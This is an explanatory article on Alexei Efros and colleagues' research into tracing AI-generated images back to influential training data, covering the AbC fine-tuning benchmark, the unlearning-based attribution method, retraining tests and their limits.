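# Alexei Efros's research on tracing AI-generated images to their training data

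## Before 2023: why the sources of a generated image are hard to find

Data attribution for image generators is the problem of identifying which training images most influenced a generated picture. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney turn a user's typed description, the prompt, into a picture that usually matches none of the images the model learned from. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote three papers on the problem between 2023 and 2025 with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Adobe Research. The first, *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023), starts from the broadly accepted point that billions of training images cannot all matter equally to one output. Lawsuits and licensing deals now depend on identifying the ones that matter most, according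 to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026).

### How a diffusion model learns and draws

All three papers deal with diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from pictures. Training needs a large collection of images with captions. The training program picks an image, picks a noise level (typically a whole number from 1 to 1,000) and mixes random static into the image, faintly at the low levels and almost to the point of blotting it out at the top. The network receives the noisy image, the caption and the noise level, and has to predict the static. The training loss is its average squared error:

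$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, $c$ is the caption, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of that noise. $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, noise levels and draws of noise. At each training step, the program shifts the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss.

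The same formula also gives the loss on a single image. A high loss means the model represents that image badly. Anyone with access to the model can compute the loss on any image, including one the model has just generated, and the later attribution methods depend on this.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and a prompt. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, often about fifty times, until a clean image is left. The program does not look up any training images during this process, so they affect the result only through the network's parameters. All of the training images adjusted the same parameters, and the model keeps no record of which image caused which change.

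### Neighbouring problems

Some questions that sound like attribution are easier to pose and check. Model attribution means identifying which generator made a picture, and it is still an active research area, with recent work including *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026). Membership inference means determining whether a given image was in the training set, but an image can have been there and had almost no effect on the generated picture. It may also be possible to identify which artist's name the user typed, the subject of *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025), but the name is part of the request and doesn't show which paintings the model learned the style from.

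Image generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, and a search for matching images then finds the source. Wang and colleagues treat this as a special case in which a single training image has close to 100% of the influence. They wanted to address the ordinary case, where the output looks slightly like many training images without closely resembling any of them.

### Influence as a counterfactual

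A training image may influence an output that it doesn't closely resemble. The team settled on a definition of influence from *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024). A set of training images is influential for an output if a model retrained from scratch without that set can no longer produce the same output.

"The same output" is a useful standard only if retraining on the same data gives similar pictures. Kristian Georgiev and colleagues found in 2023 that two diffusion models trained independently on the same data produce very similar pictures from the same starting noise and prompt. So a researcher can retrain a model without some images, reuse the original noise and prompt, and check whether it still produces the original picture.

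The definition uses sets of images because images can be influential together even when none of them is influential alone. Suppose the training data contain two nearly identical photographs of a tower, and either would be enough to teach the model to draw it. The model could still draw the tower if one photograph were removed, but not if both were.

But defining the sources as a set of images means searching through possible sets. MSCOCO, a research collection of 118,287 captioned images, is tiny by the field's standards, yet the number of ways to choose 500 images from it has about 1,400 digits, and testing each choice requires training a new model. Removing one image at a time instead would still take 118,287 training runs. For LAION-400M, a public collection of image-caption pairs from the web, it would take about 400 million, and LAION-5B is more than ten times larger. Even a modest number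 of retrainings is too many for a full-sized model. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) ran the retraining tests in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* only on MSCOCO because repeating them on Stable Diffusion would have required too much computation.

A second difficulty is arguably worse than the expense. Without the direct test, nobody can check whether a method that ranks 400 million images by supposed influence has ranked them correctly. The team's 2023 benchmark was a first attempt to supply known answers for such checks.

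Later theoretical work includes a talk from May 2026, Mathematical Sciences Institutes' *How to Sketch a Learning Algorithm* (2026), which presents a scheme for predicting how a model would behave if any chosen part of its training data had been absent. Preparation takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as much computation as ordinary training, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, and the scheme has to store about that many models. For an error of 0.1, that is on the order of a hundred training runs, ignoring logarithmic factors. A hundred is far fewer than 400 million, but still a lot for anyone paying to train a commercial model. The scheme also predicts the effect of deleting a subset that someone has already chosen, so finding the right subset is a separate problem.

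### Older substitutes for retraining

The substitute that requires the least computation is similarity search. A network such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, or DINO, which was trained on pictures without labels, turns each image into a feature embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Researchers compute the embedding of every training image once, store it, and then look up the images closest to the generated picture. This scales to hundreds of millions of images. But CLIP and DINO were trained for other tasks, and resemblance is only a clue to influence. A generated stop sign will closely match thousands of photographs of stop signs, though the model could probably have generated it without any particular handful of them.

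Influence functions use calculus to estimate how removing a training example would change a model's error, without retraining the model. The idea comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. If one training example counted very slightly less in the loss, the best parameters would shift a little, and the curvature of the loss determines how far and in which direction. A further step converts that shift into a change in the model's error on a test item. Extrapolating from this small reduction in weight to full removal gives the estimate.

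*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with applying influence functions to large models. The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither is true of large networks. The method also uses the curvature of the loss, which is a table with one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, the table would have a billion billion entries, so in practice everyone approximates it. The method also needs a separate calculation for every training image. Later studies found that the estimates vary with model size and training settings. One of them, by Juhan Bae and colleagues in 2022, found that in deep networks influence functions approximate a different quantity from the true effect of leaving an example out, which weakens the case for using them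 in place of the counterfactual test.

In 2020, Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang still used retraining, but they trained many models, each on a random part of the data, and compared the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. The idea behind this is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, which gives each player the average of what they add across all the line-ups they could join. Removing either of the two tower photographs alone changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time test scores both at zero, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

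The exact calculation needs a model for every possible subset of images, which is $2^N$ models for $N$ images. In the slides for their 2024 paper, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues rule this out because it takes too much computation. Sampling greatly reduces the number of models, but Feldman and Zhang were working with classifiers, which only label images and take far less computation to train than large generators. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that only the best-funded organisations can afford even one training run of a large generator.

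### The authors and Adobe's part

Sheng-Yu Wang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, is first author of all three papers. Efros, Jun-Yan Zhu and Richard Zhang co-wrote all three. Zhu runs Carnegie Mellon's Generative Intelligence Lab, and Zhang works at Adobe Research. Aaron Hertzmann, also of Adobe Research, read a draft of the 2023 paper and co-wrote the other two.

The papers don't specify who did what, but the origins of some parts of the work are clear. Zhu, Zhang and others had earlier developed Custom Diffusion, the fine-tuning tool behind the 2023 benchmark. Many of the benchmark's art images came from Behance, a portfolio site that Adobe owns. Efros and Zhu had worked together since at least 2017, when they co-wrote pix2pix, a system for turning sketches into pictures. Zhu's slides, *Ensuring Data Ownership in Generative Visual Models*, include pix2pix as background. Efros's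 link with Adobe's products is older. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computing Pioneer Helping AI See*, as a graduate student he devised a way to patch holes in photographs, and Photoshop later adopted a version of it for its "content-aware fill" tool.

The 2023 project began while Wang was an intern at Adobe, which paid for part of it with a gift. The 2024 paper lists no Adobe funding, only a Packard Fellowship, a JPMorgan Chase award and grants from the US National Science Foundation, although two of its five authors were Adobe employees. Adobe is among the funders again in 2025.

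Adobe has a commercial interest in tracing the sources of generated images. It sells Firefly, an image generator, and it sells software to the illustrators and photographers whose work such generators are trained on, so it would benefit from a cheap and credible tracing method. That interest is relevant when judging the team's favourable results, but the team released its code with all three papers, so outsiders can rerun the tests.

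### Efros on data

By the time Efros took up the subject, he had been arguing for more than twenty years that data drive progress in his field more than algorithms do. He made the argument most fully in a 2024 lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a yearly meeting of prizewinners and young researchers. TIB, Germany's national library of science and technology, has the recording and transcript under the title *Are We (Still!) Not Giving Data Enough Credit?*

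Efros's best evidence there comes from work on locating photographs. In 2008 he and a student guessed where a picture was taken by finding its nearest matches among six million GPS-tagged images and taking a vote among them. Google researchers later got much better results with a deep neural network and more data. Efros, who was reviewing their paper, asked for a comparison using equal amounts of data, and the network's advantage disappeared. He limited the lesson to that task. His other examples are less rigorous. He gave three generators of quite different design the prompt "squirrel reaching for a nut" and got three comparable squirrels, which he thought was because the generators had learned from much the same images. The example illustrates his point well, but it is only one prompt, and the results were judged by eye.

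In the lecture, Efros used data attribution to make image generators seem less magical. He showed a generated monster of leaves and vines, then the training images that had most influenced it, many of them paintings of similar things. He suggested that the model may be doing something like interpolation, blending pictures it already holds. He did not explain the algorithm, but the team's only method that could search a collection of that size at the time was the 2023 one, which ranks images by closeness in an embedding. Such a search finds similar-looking images whether or not the model blended them, so the retrieved images support his suggestion less strongly than they appear to.

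In the same lecture, Efros described a separate experiment that bears more directly on interpolation. He and his colleagues fine-tuned 60,000 copies of a model, each on a different person, and treated each copy's parameters as a point in space. Simple weighted sums of those points gave new, working models of people outside the set, including Efros. This is good evidence that one can interpolate between closely related models of faces, but it doesn't establish that an ordinary output is a blend of a few identifiable training images, which is what attribution would need.

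In a lecture abstract published by MIAI (2025), an AI institute in Grenoble, Efros argued that generative AI is better thought of as a kind of data storage, with built-in search and interpolation, than as a set of intelligent agents. On this view, the training images are the stored data, and attribution means trying to work out which of them contributed to a generated image when nobody kept a record. In *We Are (Still!) Not Giving Data Enough Credit*, Efros (2025) gives visual data attribution as one example of what very simple algorithms can do with the right data.

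The "credit" in these titles is scientific credit, the recognition that a result came from the data rather than from a clever algorithm. The lectures do not argue for paying artists. Efros comes closest to discussing art in a reply at a press conference in Heidelberg, which Mihai reported in *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*. Asked whether AI would bring real novelty to literature or the arts, he doubted it, because the space of possibilities there is infinite, while in chess it is closed. He said "we are not going to see a computer artist anytime soon".

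Efros seems to have made no public statement of his own on copyright or artists' pay. The record consists of three jointly written papers, all of which mention the hope that attribution could help reward the people whose images train the models. In Carnegie Mellon University's article publicising the 2023 work, *Addressing Copyright, Compensation Issues in Generative AI* (2023), Wang spoke of fairly compensating data owners, and Zhu spoke of researchers' responsibility for the social issues their work raises.

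## 2023: a benchmark built by fine-tuning on known images

Nobody knows which training images influenced an ordinary generated picture, so Wang and colleagues made pictures for which they knew at least one of the influences. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which means they trained the finished model a little further, using an image they chose, called the exemplar. Then they generated new pictures with the fine-tuned model. The exemplar must have influenced these pictures, so a good attribution method should pick it out from a large pool of other training images. The team named the benchmark Attribution by Customization (AbC).

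Adding an image this way takes minutes, and the unaltered Stable Diffusion serves as the model "without" it. The drawback is that an exemplar comes last, alone or with a few similar images, and has its own word in the prompt. An ordinary training image is one of hundreds of millions and has none of these advantages.

### Building the benchmark

The fine-tuning tool was Custom Diffusion, which Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*. When they fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion on a new subject, the cross-attention layers changed the most, although these hold only 5% of the parameters. These layers combine the prompt with the developing picture. Custom Diffusion changes only their "key" and "value" matrices, which take in the text, and learns a new word, $V^*$, for the subject. If the subject is a particular dog, a user can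 then ask for "a $V^*$ dog" to get pictures of it. Training takes about six minutes on two A100 graphics processors, and each new model takes up 75 MB of storage, compared with 3 GB for DreamBooth, a rival method that changes every parameter.

Custom Diffusion normally also trains on 200 ordinary images with similar captions. Without them, a model that has learned "moongate", a circular garden gate, starts drawing moongates when the user asks for a moon. Wang and colleagues left these images out because they would only ask for the exemplar, and they stopped after 125 training steps instead of the usual 250. They made more than 18,000 models. Even if each took the full six minutes, training them all would take about 76 days on a single pair of processors, which is feasible for a university group with more than one pair.

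For objects, the team fine-tuned 6,930 models, each on a single photograph. They used ten photographs from each of 693 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a research image collection. For styles, they fine-tuned 11,362 models, each on a small group of images. Most of the groups came from BAM-FG, a collection of Behance artwork, and had about seven images on average, which users had judged to share a style. The other 255 groups had about twelve paintings each and came from Artchive, a website of paintings by well-known artists such as Cézanne and Botero.

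The team used two kinds of prompt for each model. ChatGPT generated varied scenes, such as a $V^*$ cat grooming itself or "the magic of the forest" in the style of $V^*$ art. Objects generated from these prompts mostly look like photographs, so the team also used templates that specified a watercolour, a tattoo or some other medium. For styles, the templates specified flowers, rivers and other subjects in the style of the exemplars. In total, the models produced about 1.2 million object pictures and 3 million style pictures.

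The team also wanted to train on this data, so they reserved 100 of the ImageNet classes, all of Artchive and ten prompts of each kind for testing. That way, a method could not do well simply by learning the classes, artists or wording of the training examples.

Wang and colleagues removed by hand the object categories for which Custom Diffusion did not reproduce the exemplar faithfully. This was sensible, because a model that has failed to learn its exemplar makes a poor test case. But as a result, nearly every object exemplar in AbC visibly resembles the images made from it, so the benchmark favours methods based on resemblance and hardly tests whether a method can detect influence without it.

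### Finding the exemplar among a million images

In the test, a method receives a generated picture and ranks a pool containing the exemplars and a million random images from LAION-400M. The main measure is Recall@10, the proportion of the picture's exemplars that appear among the ten highest-ranked images. A random ranking would score about 0.00001. A perfect ranking for a style with twelve exemplars scores only 0.83, because only ten of the twelve can appear in the top ten, so the measure is slightly stricter for styles than for objects.

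The team compared six networks that turn images into embeddings. CLIP, DINO, MoCo and ViT are general-purpose. MoCo learned from unlabelled images, and ViT learned to classify images. SSCD is specialized for detecting copies of images, and ALADIN for measuring similarity of style. The table gives average Recall@10 before and after the team tuned each embedding on the AbC training data, with objects and styles combined.

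| Embedding | Objects, untuned | Objects, tuned | Styles, untuned | Styles, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ViT | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| MoCo | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| CLIP | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| SSCD (copies) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ALADIN (style) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Untuned embeddings do far better than chance. They score 0.19 to 0.55 on objects, so even the best misses the exemplar photograph almost half the time. Their scores on styles are only 0.17 to 0.23, which means every one misses more than three quarters of the exemplars. Styles are probably harder because the generated picture shows a different subject from the exemplar paintings.

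The networks built for specific tasks do worse than the general ones. A copy detector is designed to find near-duplicates, but a generated image can differ a lot from its exemplar. ALADIN's result is more surprising, because it was built to compare styles and still trails ViT, DINO and CLIP on them. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad training on large collections is the better starting point. On objects, though, DINO, ViT and MoCo have an advantage over CLIP because they were trained on ImageNet, the source of the exemplars, so they had already seen the 100 classes held out from fine-tuning.

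The kind of prompt affects scores about as much as the choice of network. DINO averages 0.66 on objects for the ChatGPT scenes but 0.45 when the prompt asks for another medium. Given a charcoal drawing of a bird, a method might reasonably return photographs of birds or charcoal drawings of other things, but the benchmark counts only the exemplar as correct.

### What the tuning learns

To improve the embeddings, Wang and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains a network to put matching pairs close together and mismatched ones far apart. They left each network as it was and added two linear maps on top, one for real training images and one for generated pictures. A linear map here is a table of weights that mixes the numbers of an embedding into a new list of the same length. In each training step, the program draws a batch of up to 1,024 models and takes one exemplar and one generated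 picture from each. If $t_i$ is the mapped embedding of exemplar $i$ and $s_i$ that of its generated picture, the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot s_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_i\cdot s_j}} - \log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot s_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j\cdot s_i}}$$

The first term is small when the exemplar is closer to its own generated picture than to the others in the batch, and the second is small when the picture is closer to its own exemplar than to other exemplars. The mismatched images are always other exemplars. If the team had used LAION images instead, the maps could have lowered the loss just by learning to distinguish ImageNet photographs from web pictures.

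The maps overfit badly without a constraint, so the team added a penalty, $\lVert W^\top W - I\rVert$ for each map $W$. The penalty is zero when the map only rotates or reflects the embedding, which preserves the distances the original network learned. Without the penalty, tuned DINO scored 0.08 on styles, down from 0.20 before tuning. A more flexible map, a small two-layer network, did even worse on objects.

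With the penalty, every embedding improves on objects, and all but the copy detector improve noticeably on styles. CLIP gains the most, rising from 0.34 to 0.46 on objects and from 0.20 to 0.28 on styles. Its gains on the reserved ImageNet classes and on Artchive are at least as large as on the sources used in training, so the maps did not just memorise particular classes or artists.

It's less clear that the tuned models learned anything about influence. In a control experiment in the appendix, Wang and colleagues made pairs without any fine-tuning. They had a captioning program describe a real image, put the description into their prompts and generated pictures with ordinary Stable Diffusion. The generated picture and the real image show similar things, but the team had not added the real image to the model. Tuning CLIP on these control pairs raised its average Recall@10 from 0.271 to 0.359,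 while the same number of genuine AbC pairs raised it to 0.363. DINO's score rose from 0.376 to 0.393 with the control pairs and to 0.406 with the genuine ones. The genuine pairs did better, as the team points out, but only slightly. The control pairs were enough to produce nearly all of CLIP's gain and more than half of DINO's.

DINO tuned only on object photographs does slightly better on styles (0.235) than DINO tuned only on styles (0.225). This also suggests that the maps mostly learn to correct for general differences between generated and real pictures, rather than learning how a style passes from an artist's work into a generated picture.

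*Unsupervised Synthetic Image Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the benchmark, adds to the doubt. Liu and colleagues tuned similar linear maps on the AbC images without the labels linking each generated image to its exemplar. Their method adjusts the real and generated embeddings separately to make the numbers within each embedding statistically independent of one another, and a constraint again keeps the maps close to rotations. With DINO it reached an average Recall@5 of 0.386, against about 0.38 for the version tuned on pairs, and it also scored higher with MoCo and ViT. With CLIP it scored clearly lower, 0.26 against 0.32. They attribute the supervised version's weaker results to ambiguous pairs. Together with the control experiment, these results suggest that tuning CLIP requires matched pairs, though they hardly need to be causal, and that DINO can be tuned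 without pairs.

### Turning similarity into percentages

An embedding gives a ranking, but a user may want to know how much more weight the first image deserves than the fiftieth. Wang and colleagues therefore convert similarities into percentages, their "soft influence scores". For a training image $x$ with similarity $s_x$ to the generated picture, the score is

$$\hat{P}(x) = \frac{\max\left(0,\; e^{(s_x - s_{\max})/\tau} - \lambda\right)}{\sum_j \max\left(0,\; e^{(s_j - s_{\max})/\tau} - \lambda\right)}$$

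where $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity in the pool and the sum runs over all the images. The temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the score falls as similarity drops, and the threshold $\lambda$ sets weak matches to exactly zero.

Suppose the pool has three images, with similarities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. At a temperature of 1 with no threshold, the exponentials are 1, 0.905 and 0.670. Dividing each by their sum gives about 39, 35 and 26 percent, so the poor match gets about a quarter of the total. At a temperature of 0.05, the exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.0003. Subtracting a threshold of 0.01 leaves 0.99, 0.125 and 0, and dividing by the sum gives about 89, 11 and 0 percent, with the ranking unchanged.

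With a million images, a temperature of 1 is useless because every image gets less than 0.0003%. The team chose the temperature and threshold by fitting them to AbC, with the target of dividing 100% equally among the exemplars and giving nothing to any other image. In one of their examples, this raised the top image's share from 0.0002% to 34%.

A score therefore estimates the chance that an image was an exemplar, given that the picture came from a model fine-tuned on exemplars. It does not measure how much of the picture the image caused. In one of the team's illustrations, the highest score for a generated picture in the style of the painter Alfred Sisley is about 35% with untuned CLIP and 17% with tuned CLIP, even though the picture and the model that made it are the same. The scores also add up to 100% by construction, so some images will always receive credit, however poor the best matches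 are.

When the team applied the scores to ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures and searched all of LAION-400M, the top images for three examples scored between about 0.2% and 1.2%. The matches look sensible, such as paintings of the Last Supper for a generated picture of that kind. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the many similar images in LAION, which share the total. The formula does work this way, but an ordinary picture has no exemplar, so the scores can't be checked against a right answer. Before using these percentages to pay artists, someone would have to show that they reflect how much each image influenced the output.

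The method passes an easier check, which uses Stable Diffusion outputs that other researchers had already identified as near-copies of training images. It gave the copied training images high scores, and the scores dropped sharply after the last close match.

### How far the results carry over

AbC is useful for real attribution only if a method that does well with one exemplar, or a few similar ones, also does well when a model has learned from many unrelated images. To test this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on random sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 images from MSCOCO. Each MSCOCO image has several captions, so they trained with one and used the others as prompts. They searched for the fine-tuning images in a pool of LAION images, and compared each embedding's performance on this task with its performance on AbC.

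The correlation between the two was 0.85 for one image, 0.89 for ten and 0.79 for a hundred, but only 0.10 for a thousand. Wang and colleagues call the relationship "less prominent" at that size and acknowledge that a gap remains between their benchmark and general attribution. Success rates were already low with ten fine-tuning images, when even the best embeddings placed only about 5% of them in the top ten.

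This result is hard to interpret because the labels become less accurate as the fine-tuning set grows. The test counts every fine-tuning image as a correct answer for every generated picture. That is reasonable with one image, but if the model has learned from a thousand and the prompt describes a bus, most of the thousand have nothing to do with the picture. A method that correctly ignored them would score badly. The collapse at 1,000 images may therefore reflect poor labels as much as poor embeddings, and the experiment can't separate the two. Either way, it gives no support for relying on AbC rankings at the scale of LAION, which has hundreds of thousands of times more images.

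AbC's own labels have a similar flaw in the other direction. A picture of a $V^*$ cat as a watercolour gets its watercolour look, and much of its general resemblance to a cat, from images in Stable Diffusion's original training data. AbC counts all of those images as wrong answers. The team acknowledges this label noise, but argues that the data are still informative on average because fine-tuning gives the exemplar extra weight. That is a fair defence of using AbC to compare methods over thousands of pictures, but it doesn't help someone who needs the sources of one particular picture.

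The team also left open how to trace the parts of a picture separately. A single similarity score covers the whole image, but the owner of a cartoon character cares about the character, not the pencil style it is drawn in. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a variant of influence functions. It estimates how each training image would shift the model's parameters, and compares that with the shift that would make one chosen concept, such as "Pikachu", more likely to appear. On 48 AbC samples, the full method reached a Recall@10 of 0.955, compared with 0.04 for the standard method it builds on.

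That is far above anything in the 2023 paper, but the two tests differ considerably. Park and colleagues searched 100,000 LAION images instead of a million. They also kept Stable Diffusion's parameters fixed and used the exemplars to train only the new word $V^*$. Their method is told which concept to look for, while the 2023 embeddings are computed from the finished picture alone. Park and colleagues write that AbC "lacks generality for large-scale training regimes", but they still consider it the most reliable test available for attributing single concepts.

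The more basic limit is that AbC tests influence by adding an image, while the team later defined influence by the effect of removing images. By 2024, Wang and colleagues had found that embeddings tuned on AbC carried over only partly to models trained from scratch, and they switched to a method based on forgetting.

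## 2024 and 2025: finding sources by making a model forget its output

In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced Attribution by Unlearning (AbU), which works on the image generator itself instead of comparing pictures. Unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it. One way to find sources is to make the model unlearn a training image and check how much worse it then represents the generated picture, but this requires a separate unlearning run for every training image.

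The team makes the model unlearn the generated picture, as though it had been in the training data, and then checks which training images the model now represents worse. This takes only one unlearning run per generated picture, rather than one per training image, but the team still has to compute the loss on every training image.

### Forgetting one picture and little else

Training lowers the loss, so the simplest way to make a model forget a picture is to adjust its parameters to raise the loss on that picture. But this also damages the model's ability to generate unrelated images. When the team tried it, the training images whose loss rose most were no more influential than images picked at random.

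AbU therefore adds a term that protects the rest of the training data. It minimises

$$-\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)+\sum_{z}\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\;\approx\;-\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)+\frac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

where $\hat z$ is the generated picture with its prompt, $z$ is a training image with its caption, $N$ is the number of training images and $\theta_0$ is the original set of parameters. The first term rewards a high loss on the generated picture, and the sum keeps the loss on the training images low. Computing that sum at every step would mean going through the whole training set, so the right-hand side replaces it with a penalty for moving away from $\theta_0$ (leaving out a constant).

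$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which sets how heavily a change to each parameter is penalized. The team keeps only its diagonal, which has one number per parameter. Each number is the square of the loss gradient, averaged over the training images, where the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter increases. A large number means the parameter matters to much of the training set, so changing it is penalized more. Like influence functions, the approximation assumes that training ended near a minimum of the loss.

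Newton's method, which divides a gradient by the curvature, then gives the update

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size. One step was enough for a model trained on MSCOCO, but customised versions of Stable Diffusion needed 100. AbU applies the update only to the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, the same ones that Custom Diffusion changes. On MSCOCO, this identified influential images better than updating all the parameters did.

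If $\theta_{-\hat z}$ stands for the parameters after unlearning, a training image's score is its loss afterwards minus its loss before:

$$\tau(\hat z,z)=\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_{-\hat z})-\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$$

The images whose loss increases most rank first. To save time, the team computes the loss at every 50th or 100th noise level instead of all 1,000.

### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two parameters and $F=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, so the training set depends more heavily on the first. The gradient for the generated picture is $(2,1)$, and $\alpha/N$ is 0.1. Dividing the gradient by $F$ gives $(0.5,1)$, so the step is $(0.05,0.1)$.

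Suppose training image A has gradient $(3,0)$ and training image B has gradient $(0,3)$. To first order, an image's loss rises by the dot product of its gradient and the step. The rise is $3\times0.05=0.15$ for A and $3\times0.1=0.30$ for B, so B ranks first. Without $F$, the step would be $(0.2,0.1)$, and A would rank first with 0.60 to B's 0.30.

A scores well without $F$ because A and the generated picture both depend strongly on the first parameter. Much of the training set does too, so this is weak evidence that A in particular was a source. Dividing by $F$ discounts that parameter, much as a search engine discounts the word "the".

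The same arithmetic connects AbU to influence functions. For a single tiny step of size $\gamma$, the score becomes

$$\tau(\hat z,z)\approx\gamma\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta_0)$$

which is the influence function, with $F$ standing in for the full curvature. Swapping $z$ and $\hat z$ leaves the value unchanged. So, to first order, forgetting the generated picture harms a training image exactly as much as forgetting that training image would harm the generated picture. This is the best theoretical reason for reversing the roles, though it only holds for small steps. AbU takes larger steps, sometimes many of them, and measures the new loss directly instead of extrapolating from the gradient. Whether the symmetry survives that is an empirical question.

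### Removing the top images and retraining

Wang and colleagues tested attribution methods with the leave-K-out test. They used 110 pictures generated by a diffusion model that Georgiev's group had trained on MSCOCO. For each picture, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images that a method ranked highest, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and measured how much the loss on the picture rose compared with the original model. They also had the new model regenerate the picture from the same noise and prompt, and compared the result with the original.

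Each attribution method required 330 new models, and each model took about 16 hours to train. The MSCOCO experiments used about 77,000 hours of computing time on A100 graphics processors, or nearly nine years on a single one.

The strongest methods competing with AbU were TRAK and D-TRAK, which both use influence functions. TRAK, by Sung Min Park and colleagues, compresses the gradient of every training image by random projection, stores it and compares it with the gradient of the generated picture. In this test it averaged results over 20 separately trained models. D-TRAK, by Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues, works well with one model. It computes gradients of $\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, the squared size of the predicted noise, instead of the usual loss, $\lVert\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\rVert^2$. Zheng and colleagues could not explain theoretically why this helps, and the same change made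 AbU worse.

The table gives the rise in loss in thousandths and the mean squared pixel change in hundredths. Higher numbers mean the method found images with more influence.

| Method | Loss rise, K = 500 | K = 1,000 | K = 4,000 | Pixel change, K = 500 | K = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| DINO | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| DINO tuned on AbC | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
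| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| AbU | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Removing 500 random images raises the loss by about 3.5, and so does removing 4,000, probably because any retrained model represents the original model's picture slightly worse. Only an increase above 3.5 is therefore evidence that the removed images influenced the picture. Removing the 500 images AbU ranked highest raised the loss as much as removing about 57,500 random ones, nearly half the training set. The equivalent figures were 55,800 for D-TRAK and 44,300 for DINO.

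AbU's lead over D-TRAK is 0.1 to 0.2, which is within the error bars (standard errors of 0.16 to 0.33). D-TRAK also changed the pixels more at every value of K, while the two were about level when the pictures' CLIP embeddings were compared. The team defines influence by whether the model can still produce the picture, and comparing pictures tests that more directly than comparing losses. These results are good evidence that AbU finds influential images, but they don't show that it finds them better than D-TRAK.

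The 2023 tuning helped little outside its own benchmark. On the loss measure, DINO tuned on AbC did no better than ordinary DINO, and tuning improved CLIP only slightly.

A method could do well on this test by picking images whose removal damages the whole model. The team checked for this on 40 pictures and found that the damage was mostly specific to the target picture. With 4,000 images removed, the CLIP similarity between the original and regenerated versions averaged 0.61 for the target, compared with 0.83 for pictures with similar captions and 0.79 for unrelated ones.

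### Results on the 2023 benchmark

The team tested AbU on Stable Diffusion with the AbC benchmark. They chose ten object models and ten style models, generated 20 pictures from each, and searched for the exemplars among 100,000 LAION images. Although the AbC embeddings had been tuned for this task, AbU did about as well on objects and clearly better on styles. D-TRAK came second on styles and did worse on objects.

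AbU had three advantages in this test. It used the fine-tuned model, while the embeddings were computed only from the pictures. The prompt also contained the exemplar's word, $V^*$, and removing it lowered AbU's scores, though AbU still did well overall. Finally, AbU updates exactly the matrices that Custom Diffusion had changed to learn the exemplar. The influence of an ordinary training image is spread over the whole network, so the result on styles may not carry over to ordinary images.

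### Limits of the 2024 method

AbU scores each training image separately and sorts the results, so it can miss interactions within groups of images. In the earlier example with two tower photographs, forgetting a generated tower would probably raise the loss on both, and both would rank highly. But we couldn't tell from the scores that either one alone would have been enough. *GUDA* (2026) instead makes the model unlearn a chosen group of training images, to approximate a model trained without that group.

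AbU also gives one score for the whole picture. The team showed they could restrict it to a region by unlearning only the pixels inside a box around a generated motorcycle or stop sign, and they got different training images for each. This separates objects in different places, but it can't separate a picture's style from its content, because both are everywhere in the picture.

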